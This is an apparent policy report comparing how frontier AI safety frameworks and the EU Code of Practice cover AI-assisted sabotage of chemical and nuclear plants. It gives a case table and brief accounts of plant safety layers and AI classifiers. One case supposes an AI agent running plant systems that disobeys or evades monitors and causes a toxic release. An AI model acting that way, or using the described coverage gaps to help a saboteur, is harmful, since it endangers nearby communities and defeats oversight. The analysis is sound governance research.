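# How frontier AI safety frameworks treat sabotage of chemical and nuclear facilities

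## Weapons, facilities and the thresholds in AI safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which capabilities of its models call for stronger safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Most frameworks focus on the same few dangers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. For CBRN threats, developers have mostly considered whether a model could help someone design, make or acquire a weapon.

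A toxic cloud can come from a facility as well as a weapon. Water works store chlorine, fertiliser plants store ammonia, and nuclear power stations hold spent fuel. Facility sabotage means deliberately causing an existing plant to release the toxic or radioactive material it holds, by digital or physical means. If an AI model gave someone real help with that, would it cross any threshold that a developer has published?

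Thresholds matter because they can prompt a company to strengthen its safeguards, and a capability that no threshold describes prompts no such response. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was adding stronger monitoring and rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains the threshold, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The threshold was not the only cause, since another unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

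### From threat model to safeguard

The first frameworks appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The frameworks differ considerably in detail, but they usually start with a threat model, followed by a threshold, an evaluation and a safeguard.

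A threat model is a step-by-step account of who could cause a harm, how, and where an AI model would help. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two ways to build one. Analysts may start with a catastrophe and look for points where a model would help the attacker, or start with what a model can do and project how someone might misuse it. Both methods produce scenarios that specify actors and tasks. One of the Forum's examples is a model that helps people of low or moderate skill develop a known chemical weapon.

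The threshold turns such a scenario into a stated level of capability or risk that triggers safeguards. Developers also call it a tier, an outcome or a critical capability level. The Frontier Model Forum describes the logic as "if-then". If a model has the capability, the developer considers whether its safeguards make the remaining risk low enough to deploy the model or train it further. A danger that does not meet the "if" condition does not reach this second step.

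An evaluation tests whether a model has reached the threshold or is close to it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, pairs the threshold "chem-bio weapons assistance" with an evaluation and safeguards. In the evaluation, people with technical training but no weapons expertise attempt harmless tasks that stand in for weaponization skills, and the developer compares their results with and without the model. The safeguards are refusals or filters strong enough to keep malicious users from getting meaningful help, and security against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run it privately.

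That comparison with and without the model measures uplift, which is the ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what other available tools provide. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found provides none. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, measured uplift by asking people with a little relevant education, or in the nuclear case sometimes none, to write attack plans. Some had the model and others had only public tools such as a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The result depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon compares its models with other publicly available tools, a standard that shifts as other companies release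 models.

### Broad definitions, narrow thresholds

Developers often describe a risk twice, first in a general definition and then in the threshold beneath it. The two need not match.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework, which exists alongside the older Preparedness Framework, defines CBRN risk broadly. The definition includes "attacks or accidents" and covers help with releasing "related weapons or materials" as well as with designing and acquiring them, so it clearly covers a release of chlorine from a water works.

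The tiers underneath do not seem to cover sabotage of a chemical facility. A model reaches tier 2 when it can give novices meaningful help to "create known biological or chemical threats". It reaches tier 3 when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or when, connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat by itself. OpenAI introduces these tiers as a measure of uplift in developing weapons and threats, and its examples are about finding agents, troubleshooting procedures and running a pipeline from design to deployment. A saboteur who makes a chlorine tank leak has not created the chlorine, but could be said to have created a chemical threat in the form of the cloud, since OpenAI does not define the term.

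In practice the tiers matter more than the definition, because they usually determine what gets tested. OpenAI writes that its pre-deployment evaluations measure proxies for whether a model has reached a new tier. The company also uses outside experts, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful behaviour out of a model) and monitoring after release. These might reveal a capability for sabotage, but no one is required to look for it.

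Other developers' documents have the same slant. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold headed "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. The safeguards listed for this threshold include classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content and are presumably trained to detect the threat Anthropic has named. Anthropic (2026) has revised the policy several times since, and in May it changed the threshold for novel weapons.

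Test sets also focus on weapons. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the testing company Gray Swan sorted its chemical scenarios by the step at which an attacker is stuck: synthesis, precursor acquisition, scaling up production, stabilization, weaponization, dispersal and delivery, evading detection, and choosing a target population. No category covers sabotage of a plant.

The mismatch is plainest in the Amazon study. Gupta and colleagues count the deliberate release of toxic industrial chemicals as a chemical attack, but experts graded each chemical plan on acquiring materials, producing the agent, turning it into a weapon and deploying it. "Production" means manufacturing the agent, so a participant who planned to sabotage a chlorine store would have had nothing to write under production or weaponization. The nuclear steps, which include acquiring material, transporting it and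 taking it across a border, fit sabotage of a power station even less well.

A model may still refuse a saboteur's questions, because developers train models to refuse many harmful requests that no threshold mentions. Anthropic, for example, says its Usage Policy covers concerns outside its scaling policy. A threshold also gives developers a reason to measure the capability and to build defences that hold up against determined attempts to get around them.

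### How a plant keeps its material in

Hazardous plants rely on layers of protection, some electronic and some made of steel and concrete.

The innermost electronic layer is the industrial control system, the computers and controllers that run the physical process. Sensors report temperature, pressure and flow, and controllers adjust pumps and valves to keep these readings within limits. Operators watch the readings, respond to alarms and can take over by hand. Many plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate system with its own sensors and logic that shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous. Engineers keep the two systems apart so that one fault does not disable both. This is why the Triton malware, which investigators found in the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, caused such alarm.

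Plants also have physical barriers that work without software, such as pressure vessels, mechanical relief valves and walls that contain spills. In a typical power reactor, radioactive material is held in sealed fuel rods inside a steel vessel, which is inside a containment building. Fences, guards and background checks help keep out people who might sabotage a plant. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published standards for high-risk chemical sites that call for barriers to deter and delay attackers, surveillance to detect them early, and measures against sabotage by insiders. In a separate standard on cyber sabotage, CISA lists a chemical release among the possible results of an attack on a plant's critical systems.

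A plant's safety layers can all fail together, as they did at Bhopal in India in 1984, but usually they do not. Even if an intruder gets into the control system remotely, the relief valves and the containment building still give some protection, though how much varies from plant to plant. Much of the disagreement about how seriously to take facility sabotage is about how much protection these safeguards give.

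### What sabotage skips

Someone who wants a chemical weapon has to obtain precursors without attracting attention, make the agent, keep it stable, put it into a device and carry it to the target. A group that lacks skill or money can fail at any of these steps, and a model might help with any of them, which is why developers build threat models around them. At a chemical plant, the owner has already done most of this work, legally and on an industrial scale. A saboteur instead has to get past the layers of containment, which takes knowledge of process engineering, control systems or site security. Tests of synthesis skill don't measure this knowledge. A model could do badly at every step of making and delivering a weapon and still be useful to a saboteur, or do well at every step and not be useful to one.

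People who guard such sites have long drawn this distinction. Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2006) said terrorists might target a chemical plant to release chemicals into the community, or use it as a source of chemicals for use elsewhere. The US rules for chemical sites, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), treat "release" and "theft and diversion" as separate security issues, and put chemical weapons and their precursors under theft. The rules also list "sabotage and contamination", but that heading applies to chemicals that a plant ships out. Facility sabotage in the sense used here belongs under "release". The programme's authorisation ran to July 27, 2023, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, although the definitions were still in the code in August 2026. For nuclear sites,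 the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* separates protection against "radiological sabotage" from preventing the theft or diversion of nuclear material.

The CBRN thresholds quoted above mostly cover what happens after a theft, or an attacker who makes the material from scratch. They cover little of what these rules put under the heading "release".

### Four test cases

Whether a document covers facility sabotage depends partly on how the release happens, and four cases show the differences.

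1. **A remote digital attack on a chemical plant.** Attackers use a model to help them break into the plant's control systems from elsewhere and cause a toxic release. Both a chemical threshold and a cyber threshold might apply.
2. **A remote digital attack on a nuclear site.** The route is the same but the material is radioactive. This needs its own case because developers often treat the two hazards differently. OpenAI, for instance, mentions only biological and chemical threats in its tier for novices, and says that it is still researching threat models for nuclear and radiological risks.
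3. **Sabotage by an insider or intruder whom a model advised.** An employee, or someone who gets past the fence, damages the plant by hand after a model has explained what to do. No one breaks into a computer, so a threshold for cyberattacks has nothing to take hold of.
4. **A release caused by an AI agent that operates plant systems.** An agent is a model that takes actions through software instead of only answering questions. Here it runs part of the plant and causes the release itself, through error or by acting against its instructions. There is no attacker, and so nobody who gains uplift.

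This comparison makes two assumptions so that the result depends on the wording of each document. The first is that each of the four releases is large enough to pass OpenAI's severity floor. A severity floor is the smallest harm, in deaths or money, that a document counts as catastrophic or severe, and many documents have one. OpenAI sets its floor at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while a footnote in METR's template suggests thousands of deaths. How likely a release of that size is, and whether 50 deaths is the right threshold, are separate questions. The second assumption is that the model's help is material in the three cases with a human attacker, meaning the attacker could not have done as well with manuals and a search engine.

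Each case gets one of three verdicts under a document's wording. A case is *covered* if it falls within the text as written. For example, a threshold for "help with any deliberate release of toxic chemicals" would cover cases 1 and 3. A case is *not covered* if the text leaves it out, as a threshold for "producing a chemical weapon" would leave out all four. A case is *undetermined* if the public text does not settle whether it is covered, usually because it does not define a key word such as "threat".

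Each verdict applies to one passage, not a whole document. A company's definition of CBRN risk may cover a case that its CBRN threshold does not, and its cyber threshold may cover case 1 even if its chemical threshold does not. An undetermined verdict may have an answer that outsiders cannot see. Under the version of the Preparedness Framework that METR compared with other companies' policies, OpenAI keeps a threat model for each risk category it tracks, and an internal advisory group reviews and approves each one. The published threshold does not show whether any of these threat models includes a chlorine store.

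## What developers' chemical and nuclear thresholds say

Anthropic and Meta both base their chemical thresholds on weapons, but neither company defines the term. It can be read narrowly or broadly, and in some cases the reading determines whether sabotage of a facility falls under a threshold.

In the narrow sense, a chemical weapon is something made to hurt people, such as a nerve agent or a shell designed to scatter one. A chlorine tank at a water works is not a weapon in this sense, whatever a saboteur does to it. In the wide sense, any toxic chemical becomes a weapon when someone uses it to do harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, takes the wide approach and treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or research, and keeps only the types and amounts that fit that purpose.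 Armies have killed people with chlorine and other ordinary industrial chemicals, so a treaty that ignored chlorine would have left out a known means of attack, but banning it outright would have closed water works. Under the Convention, chlorine is lawful while a water works uses it as a disinfectant but becomes a chemical weapon once someone sets out to poison a town with it.

"Radiological weapon" can likewise mean either a device built to scatter radioactive material or any radioactive material that someone uses to do harm, including the fuel at a power station.

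Developers probably use "weapon" in the narrow sense. Gray Swan's list of the steps where chemical attackers get stuck starts with synthesis, which fits a manufactured agent. The US rules for chemical sites also use the word narrowly, since they put chemical weapons under theft and treat release as a separate danger. Still, a company could count sabotage under a weapons threshold without changing the threshold's wording.

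Whether a threshold covers sabotage also depends on its verb. A threshold for producing a weapon excludes sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't make anything, but one for deploying or releasing a weapon can include it.

The verdicts below concern the kind of event a passage describes, not its size. A release that passes OpenAI's threshold of 50 deaths could still be too small to count as "catastrophic" for Anthropic, which uses the word for harms such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Case 3, in which a model has advised an insider or intruder, is set at a chemical plant. At a nuclear site, its verdicts would be the same as those for case 2.

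### Sabotage of a chemical plant

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 8, 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one applies to models that can significantly help people with basic technical training "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. Whether this covers the remote attack on a chemical plant or the insider advised by a model is undetermined. A broad reading probably includes both cases, since the saboteur obtains a weapon by gaining control of the chlorine and deploys it by releasing it. A narrow reading excludes both, since "obtain" might mean something closer to buying or stealing. The threshold's heading, which ends in "weapons production", also supports the narrow reading.

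This threshold also depends on who receives the help. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, but an insider may have run the plant for twenty years. A model that can help only people who already know the site does not meet the threshold, even if the attack would be impossible without its help. So even on the wide reading, the threshold covers case 3 only if the model could have helped a recent science or engineering graduate as much.

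Anthropic's higher threshold does not cover sabotage. It applies to models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. The steps Anthropic lists run from designing the agent to disseminating it, and a footnote specifies weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Chlorine released from a sabotaged plant would not qualify even if it counted as a weapon, because it is not a new agent.

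Meta builds its thresholds differently. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes one or more threat scenarios under each. A model reaches the "high" threshold if its deployment could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios. There are three chemical and biological outcomes:

- **CB 1** is the spread of known "medium-impact" biological or chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill.
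- **CB 2** is the spread of high-impact biological or chemical weapons to highly skilled people.
- **CB 3** is the development of biological weapons with new capabilities.

CB 3 does not cover chemicals. The scenarios for CB 2 involve a well-resourced group that either procures an agent and scales up its production or upgrades a weaker agent to match a stronger one, neither of which a saboteur does.

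CB 1 is harder to judge. One of its scenarios is about people mastering "complex chemical or biological workflows", which sounds like laboratory work. In the other, small cells gain the ability to "increase the potential impact of otherwise low-impact attacks". Meta's list of capabilities that would enable these scenarios includes knowledge of operational methods that make an attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. A group that meant to damage a plant and learned from a model how to turn the damage into a major release would fit that description well. But the scenario belongs to an outcome about weapons, and Meta's list of definitions has no entry for "weapon", so Cases 1 and 3 are undetermined for the same reason as at Anthropic.

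The main test in the first version of Meta's framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. In April, Meta changed the main test to whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta defines as being a material factor. This matters for sabotage because a saboteur can often turn to manuals, former colleagues or an accomplice inside the plant. A model would therefore rarely be the one thing that made the attack possible, but it could quite easily be a material factor.

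The broad definition in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both cases, but the tier for novices leaves open whether a leak from a tank counts as a chemical threat that the saboteur created. OpenAI's example for this tier gives some support to counting it. The example is accurate, detailed information, similar to what an expert would provide, that a non-specialist would struggle to find online or in manuals. A process engineer's advice fits that description as well as a chemist's does. However, the tiers measure help with developing weapons and threats, and causing a leak would be an unusual form of development, so both cases remain undetermined.

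Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026; version 3.1, April 17) describes the danger more broadly than any of these thresholds. Its CBRN category is the risk of models assisting in the "development, preparation and/or execution of a CBRN threat". The "and/or" means that help with execution alone is enough, even if the saboteur has made nothing. The framework does not define "threat" either, but a person who deliberately releases chlorine on a town has carried out a chemical threat in any ordinary sense. The category covers cases 1 and 3.

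Google measures its models against a critical capability level rather than the category. A model reaches that level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so adds to the expected harm "at severe scale". The scenarios are unpublished. The level can cover both cases if one of the scenarios involves a plant, but it covers neither if they all begin in a laboratory. The verdict is again undetermined, although someone with access to Google's scenarios could look up the answer, whereas Anthropic and Meta may never have decided whether a chlorine tank can be a weapon.

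Version 3.1 also introduced a lower "tracked" level, for a material risk of CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Google does not quantify "significant" or "severe". A lower level could matter a good deal for sabotage, since a release from a single plant usually harms the people nearby rather than a whole country. But the tracked level also refers to reference scenarios, so it does not change the earlier conclusion.

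### Sabotage of a nuclear site

Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for nuclear or radiological harm, so it does not cover case 2, the remote attack on a nuclear site, on any reading of "weapon". Version 2 of the policy was broader. Anthropic's report on its decision to strengthen its safeguards describes the threshold then in force as significant help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". On the wide reading, a deliberate release from a power station could have counted as deploying a radiological weapon. In March 2025 Anthropic added another CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes with development work. The February 2026 rewrite limited the thresholds to chemical and biological weapons, which changed the verdict on case 2 from undetermined to not covered.

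Anthropic still assesses nuclear risks but has moved them, at least on paper, from its Responsible Scaling Policy to its *Frontier Compliance Framework*. It published the framework in December 2025 to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear threats" and sorts model capabilities into tiers. According to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons production, misaligned AI and automated research, while the compliance framework covers the whole CBRN range as well as cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation.

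Anthropic's compliance framework covers nuclear and radiological harm more broadly than its voluntary policy does. This is surprising, because Anthropic describes the voluntary policy as its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. Both descriptions of the compliance framework refer to "threats" rather than "weapons", so they could cover an attack on a power station. But neither gives the wording of the tiers, and a tier can be much narrower than the category above it, as in OpenAI's framework. The descriptions therefore show that Anthropic assesses nuclear and radiological threats, but not that a model able to help sabotage a reactor would reach any tier.

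Anthropic also has a nuclear safeguard focused on weapons, a classifier it developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. To test it without exposing classified information or users' data, the company generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the classifier detected 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. One aim was to avoid refusing legitimate coursework in nuclear engineering. Questions about how a reactor's protections can fail closely resemble such coursework, so a classifier built to detect weapons queries may well miss them.

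The gap between definition and threshold is widest at OpenAI. Its definition clearly covers a radiological release, but its tier for novices is limited to biological and chemical threats. The top tier is worded slightly more loosely and would apply if an expert used the model to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI does not limit that phrase to any field, so a wholly new way of attacking a reactor might technically fit. But the example given is a new biological agent. A remote attack on a nuclear site need not involve anything new, so the tiers do not cover case 2.

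Meta's thresholds also leave out sabotage of chemical and nuclear facilities. The framework lists radiological and nuclear risk as an "emerging" area, meaning Meta thinks the risk may be catastrophic and worth investigating but does not yet test models for it. Meta added this area in April 2026, whereas Anthropic had narrowed its thresholds to chemical and biological weapons six weeks earlier.

Google is the only one of the four whose capability levels still name nuclear and radiological harm. Its CBRN category covers a remote attack on a nuclear site for the same reason that it covers an attack on a chemical plant. Whether the capability levels cover it is unclear, because nobody outside Google can see the scenarios. Google also counts only uplift to actors with low to medium resources. A state might well carry out such an attack, and a model that greatly helped a state's hackers but no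 one else would not reach the CBRN level.

### A plant run by an AI agent

CBRN thresholds are a poor fit for case 4, in which an AI agent that operates part of a plant causes the release itself. They mostly measure how much a model helps a person, and Google defines misuse as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. The thresholds that might apply cover misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

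Anthropic's threshold for "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. An agent running a chemical plant could meet all of these conditions, but the sabotage must also lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic is mainly thinking of models used inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. It expects that the threshold may later apply to models in government and other high-stakes settings.

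A toxic release could kill hundreds of people without making a global catastrophe any more likely. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, but people would notice a chlorine cloud. The threshold therefore does not cover Case 4. The same agent might cross it because of another capability, but not because of the danger to people living near the plant.

OpenAI's definitions cover case 4, whether the agent makes a mistake or disobeys. The CBRN definition includes accidents, so it covers a mistake. "Enabling" is an odd word for causing an accident, but it would be unreasonable to count a model that contributes to an accident and exclude one that causes it. The definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it, which fits an agent that releases the gas against its instructions.

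The tiers for loss of control measure how capable a model is and how well it can hide what it is doing. To reach tier 2, a model must work about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. The tiers do not take into account what machinery the model controls. They also do not cover an agent that misreads a pressure sensor, an error that requires no ability to evade detection and that a weak model is more likely to make than a strong one.

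Google's nearest equivalent is a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". An honest mistake does not meet that description, so errors are not covered. Disobedience is undetermined, because whether an agent that concealed a dangerous process from the plant's operators would meet it depends on what "significantly" means.

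Of the four developers, Meta comes closest to describing case 4, but its thresholds don't cover it. Under "physical autonomy", Meta writes that AI operating "physical infrastructure, such as water treatment facilities" and power grids could cause harm, either through its own malicious behaviour or because an attacker exploits it. The sample outcome is large-scale death, injury or property damage "resulting from the operation of physical systems", which would include an error. Meta treats both physical autonomy and nuclear risk as emerging areas and sets no threshold for either. The loss-of-control thresholds that do apply concern Meta's ability to evaluate a model before deployment and monitor it afterwards.

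Meta's first ideas for testing physical autonomy would not help much in assessing the risk to a chemical plant. One possible task is to fly a simulated drone from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture in a house. If a model could not manage simple or moderately complex tasks of this kind, Meta might rule out the danger. But an agent in a control room adjusts pumps and valves through software, so it could fail the drone test and still be able to cause a chemical release.

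### The verdicts side by side

The table separates the definitions of OpenAI and Google from the thresholds beneath them, because the two give different answers.

| Passage | Deciding words | Case 1: remote attack, chemical plant | Case 2: remote attack, nuclear site | Case 3: advised insider or intruder | Case 4: AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, thresholds | "create/obtain and deploy"; "later global catastrophe" | Undetermined | Not covered | Undetermined | Not covered |
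| OpenAI, definitions | "attacks or accidents"; "release" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI, tiers | "create known biological or chemical threats" | Undetermined | Not covered | Undetermined | Not covered |
| Google, CBRN category | "development, preparation and/or execution" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Google, capability levels | "reference scenarios"; "undermining human control" | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Error: not covered. Disobedience: undetermined |
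| Meta, outcomes and scenarios | "weapons"; "otherwise low-impact attacks" | Undetermined | Not covered | Undetermined | Not covered |

No threshold clearly covers any of the four cases. Only the broad definitions do, and meeting a definition does not trigger stronger safeguards.

Four of the open verdicts, those on cases 1 and 3 at Anthropic and Meta, depend on what "weapon" means. All four become "not covered" if the word is read narrowly, while a wide reading makes Meta's two "covered" and probably Anthropic's two as well. A one-sentence definition in each company's document would resolve most of this uncertainty. To settle their open verdicts, OpenAI would have to explain what it means by creating a chemical threat, and Google would have to publish at least an outline of its scenarios.

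The table leaves out the cyber thresholds, which might cover the two remote attacks even where the chemical and nuclear thresholds do not.

### Who settles an open verdict

For now, the companies interpret their own frameworks. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model its risk threshold. Either company could decide that sabotage of a chlorine store counts without amending its framework.

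If a developer doesn't decide whether its framework covers sabotage of chemical and nuclear plants, the default can favour release. Google deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the capability levels, on the grounds that it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. That reasoning depends on the scenarios behind those levels. If none of them involves a plant, a model could be very good at helping saboteurs and still pass, because nobody would have tested that ability. However, Google says it continues to look for new areas of severe risk, and that its other safety practices deal with dangers outside the framework.

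Anthropic's policy has a partial remedy, because the safeguards it recommends are broader than the thresholds that trigger them. Once a model reaches the lower chemical and biological threshold, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that the model will not greatly increase the chance of individuals or small teams causing "catastrophic harm". That phrase is not limited to weapons, so the argument would have to cover a sufficiently large act of sabotage. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. It does plan to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers, access controls for trusted users and security against theft.

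Anthropic already has those protections running, so the meaning of "weapon" affects what its classifiers are meant to detect more than whether it has safeguards. A classifier trained on nerve agents and pathogens may not flag a question about defeating a chlorine plant's safety systems.

Some of Anthropic's other classifiers may detect requests for help with such sabotage. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, were designed to block "cyber-physical sabotage" along with ransomware and other malware. These safeguards could stop some requests from attackers in cases 1 and 2, even though no threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy mentions such attacks. An insider in case 3 might ask only about pumps, pressures and alarms, which would give a classifier designed to detect hacking less evidence.

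Anthropic could also examine sabotage of chemical plants in its Risk Reports, without adding a threshold. The company publishes these assessments of its models' dangers every three to six months. Its policy requires each report to discuss at least the threat models behind the existing thresholds and to explain how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess, but it doesn't prevent the company from covering other risks.

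Meta's published example of a safeguard test uses BioTIER, a set of prompts related to biological weapons. In this example, Meta would require a model to refuse or answer safely on at least 80% of the prompts, and on at least 40% when testers use typical techniques to get around the safeguards, before accepting the remaining risk. Meta says it wants tests that cover all of its threat scenarios, but its experts have no reason to write questions about sabotage if they do not read CB 1 as including it.

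OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework could settle the questions still open about OpenAI. The company writes that its two frameworks together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, included Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, in its comparison of developers' policies, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 could specify whether the chemical category includes an attack on a chemical plant.

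### Other developers

METR's list of the twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025 includes these four and Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Amazon's study of CBRN uplift, like OpenAI's framework, combines a broad definition with narrower measurements.

xAI published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers that have since published or updated fuller frameworks. The index also criticises these frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds. Numbers would help with the size of a release, but not with the question of whether a release from a plant counts in the first place.

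No Chinese company appears on METR's list. The Future of Life Institute included DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in its November 2025 comparison but named no safety framework for any of them. A developer without a published framework has no public threshold for any of the four cases or for ordinary chemical weapons.

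## What laws, codes and government institutes say

OpenAI took its broad definition of CBRN risk almost word for word from a European code of practice. Safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to manage severe risks. Members of Congress have proposed further laws. These texts contain their own definitions of the risks, so they could cover what the developers' thresholds leave out.

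### Europe's definition

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A company can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that it complies, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

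The CBRN risk is the risk of "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". The definition includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing their impact, in the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials".

Because the Code's definition refers to "materials", it applies whether or not a chlorine tank counts as a weapon. Chlorine is a material, and a saboteur who lets it out of the tank has released it. The definition therefore covers the remote attack on a chemical plant (case 1), the remote attack on a nuclear site (case 2) and the insider or intruder whom a model advised (case 3). In case 3, the Code also covers a model that lets an experienced operator do much more damage, which Anthropic's lower threshold does not because it measures only help to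 people with basic technical training.

The Code's reference to "accidents" could cover an AI agent that causes a release by itself (case 4), but only if "enabling" an accident includes causing it directly. OpenAI's definition requires the same broad reading. The Code supports this reading by requiring signatories to interpret the list of risks in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm is. It also lists possible sources of risk, including "capabilities to control physical systems", poor reliability and access to critical infrastructure, all of which could apply to an agent in a control room.

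A developer could use the same rule to argue the opposite, because it also refers to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The developer could argue that a chlorine cloud stays near one plant, but this argument is weak because would-be saboteurs near every plant can use the same model. The developer could also point out that an old model can misread a pressure sensor as easily as a new one, which has some force where the agent makes a mistake. But the definition explicitly includes accidents, and signatories must assess all four specified risks, so case 4 is covered as well.

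CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the first specified risk as CBRN "threats", which leaves out accidents.

### How a narrow tier fits under a broad definition

After identifying the CBRN risk, a signatory must write scenarios in which the risk materialises, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It then compares the model with "systemic risk tiers", the Code's name for thresholds. The signatory may continue developing or release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable with a margin for error.

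The developer writes both the scenarios and the tiers. The scenarios only have to be "appropriate" in number and detail. The tiers, which are compulsory for the four specified risks, must describe model capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one level that the model has not reached. A tier such as "The model can help a novice make a known nerve agent" would meet these conditions without mentioning a release from a plant. OpenAI can therefore adopt the Code's definition and still have tiers that mostly measure help with creating weapons and threats. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example framework drawn mainly from the Code, also combines suggested language with blanks for the developer to fill in.

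The Code still requires signatories to justify how their tiers keep each identified risk acceptable, and the CBRN risk includes releases and accidents. A developer whose tiers measure only weapon-making would have to explain why a model below those tiers could not seriously help a saboteur, and it would probably have no test results to support its explanation. The Code also requires some open-ended testing for unexpected capabilities, which might happen to reveal that a model can help with sabotage.

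The European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, is best placed to ask for that explanation. Signatories must give the Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model before putting it on the market. The public gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Besides the four specified risks, signatories must list other risks that their models might pose. The Code's examples include "risks of major accidents" and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure. The Code does not define "major accident", but the EU's main law on hazardous chemical sites, the Seveso III Directive, uses the term for serious toxic releases, fires and explosions. A developer that took the example seriously would therefore have to consider chemical plants, even if its CBRN experts had not. However,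 the developer decides whether these additional risks are systemic, and it may use criteria other than tiers for them.

The Code's definition of cyber risk could include the two remote attacks. It covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including those on critical infrastructure, but does not say whether an attack on a single plant counts as large-scale.

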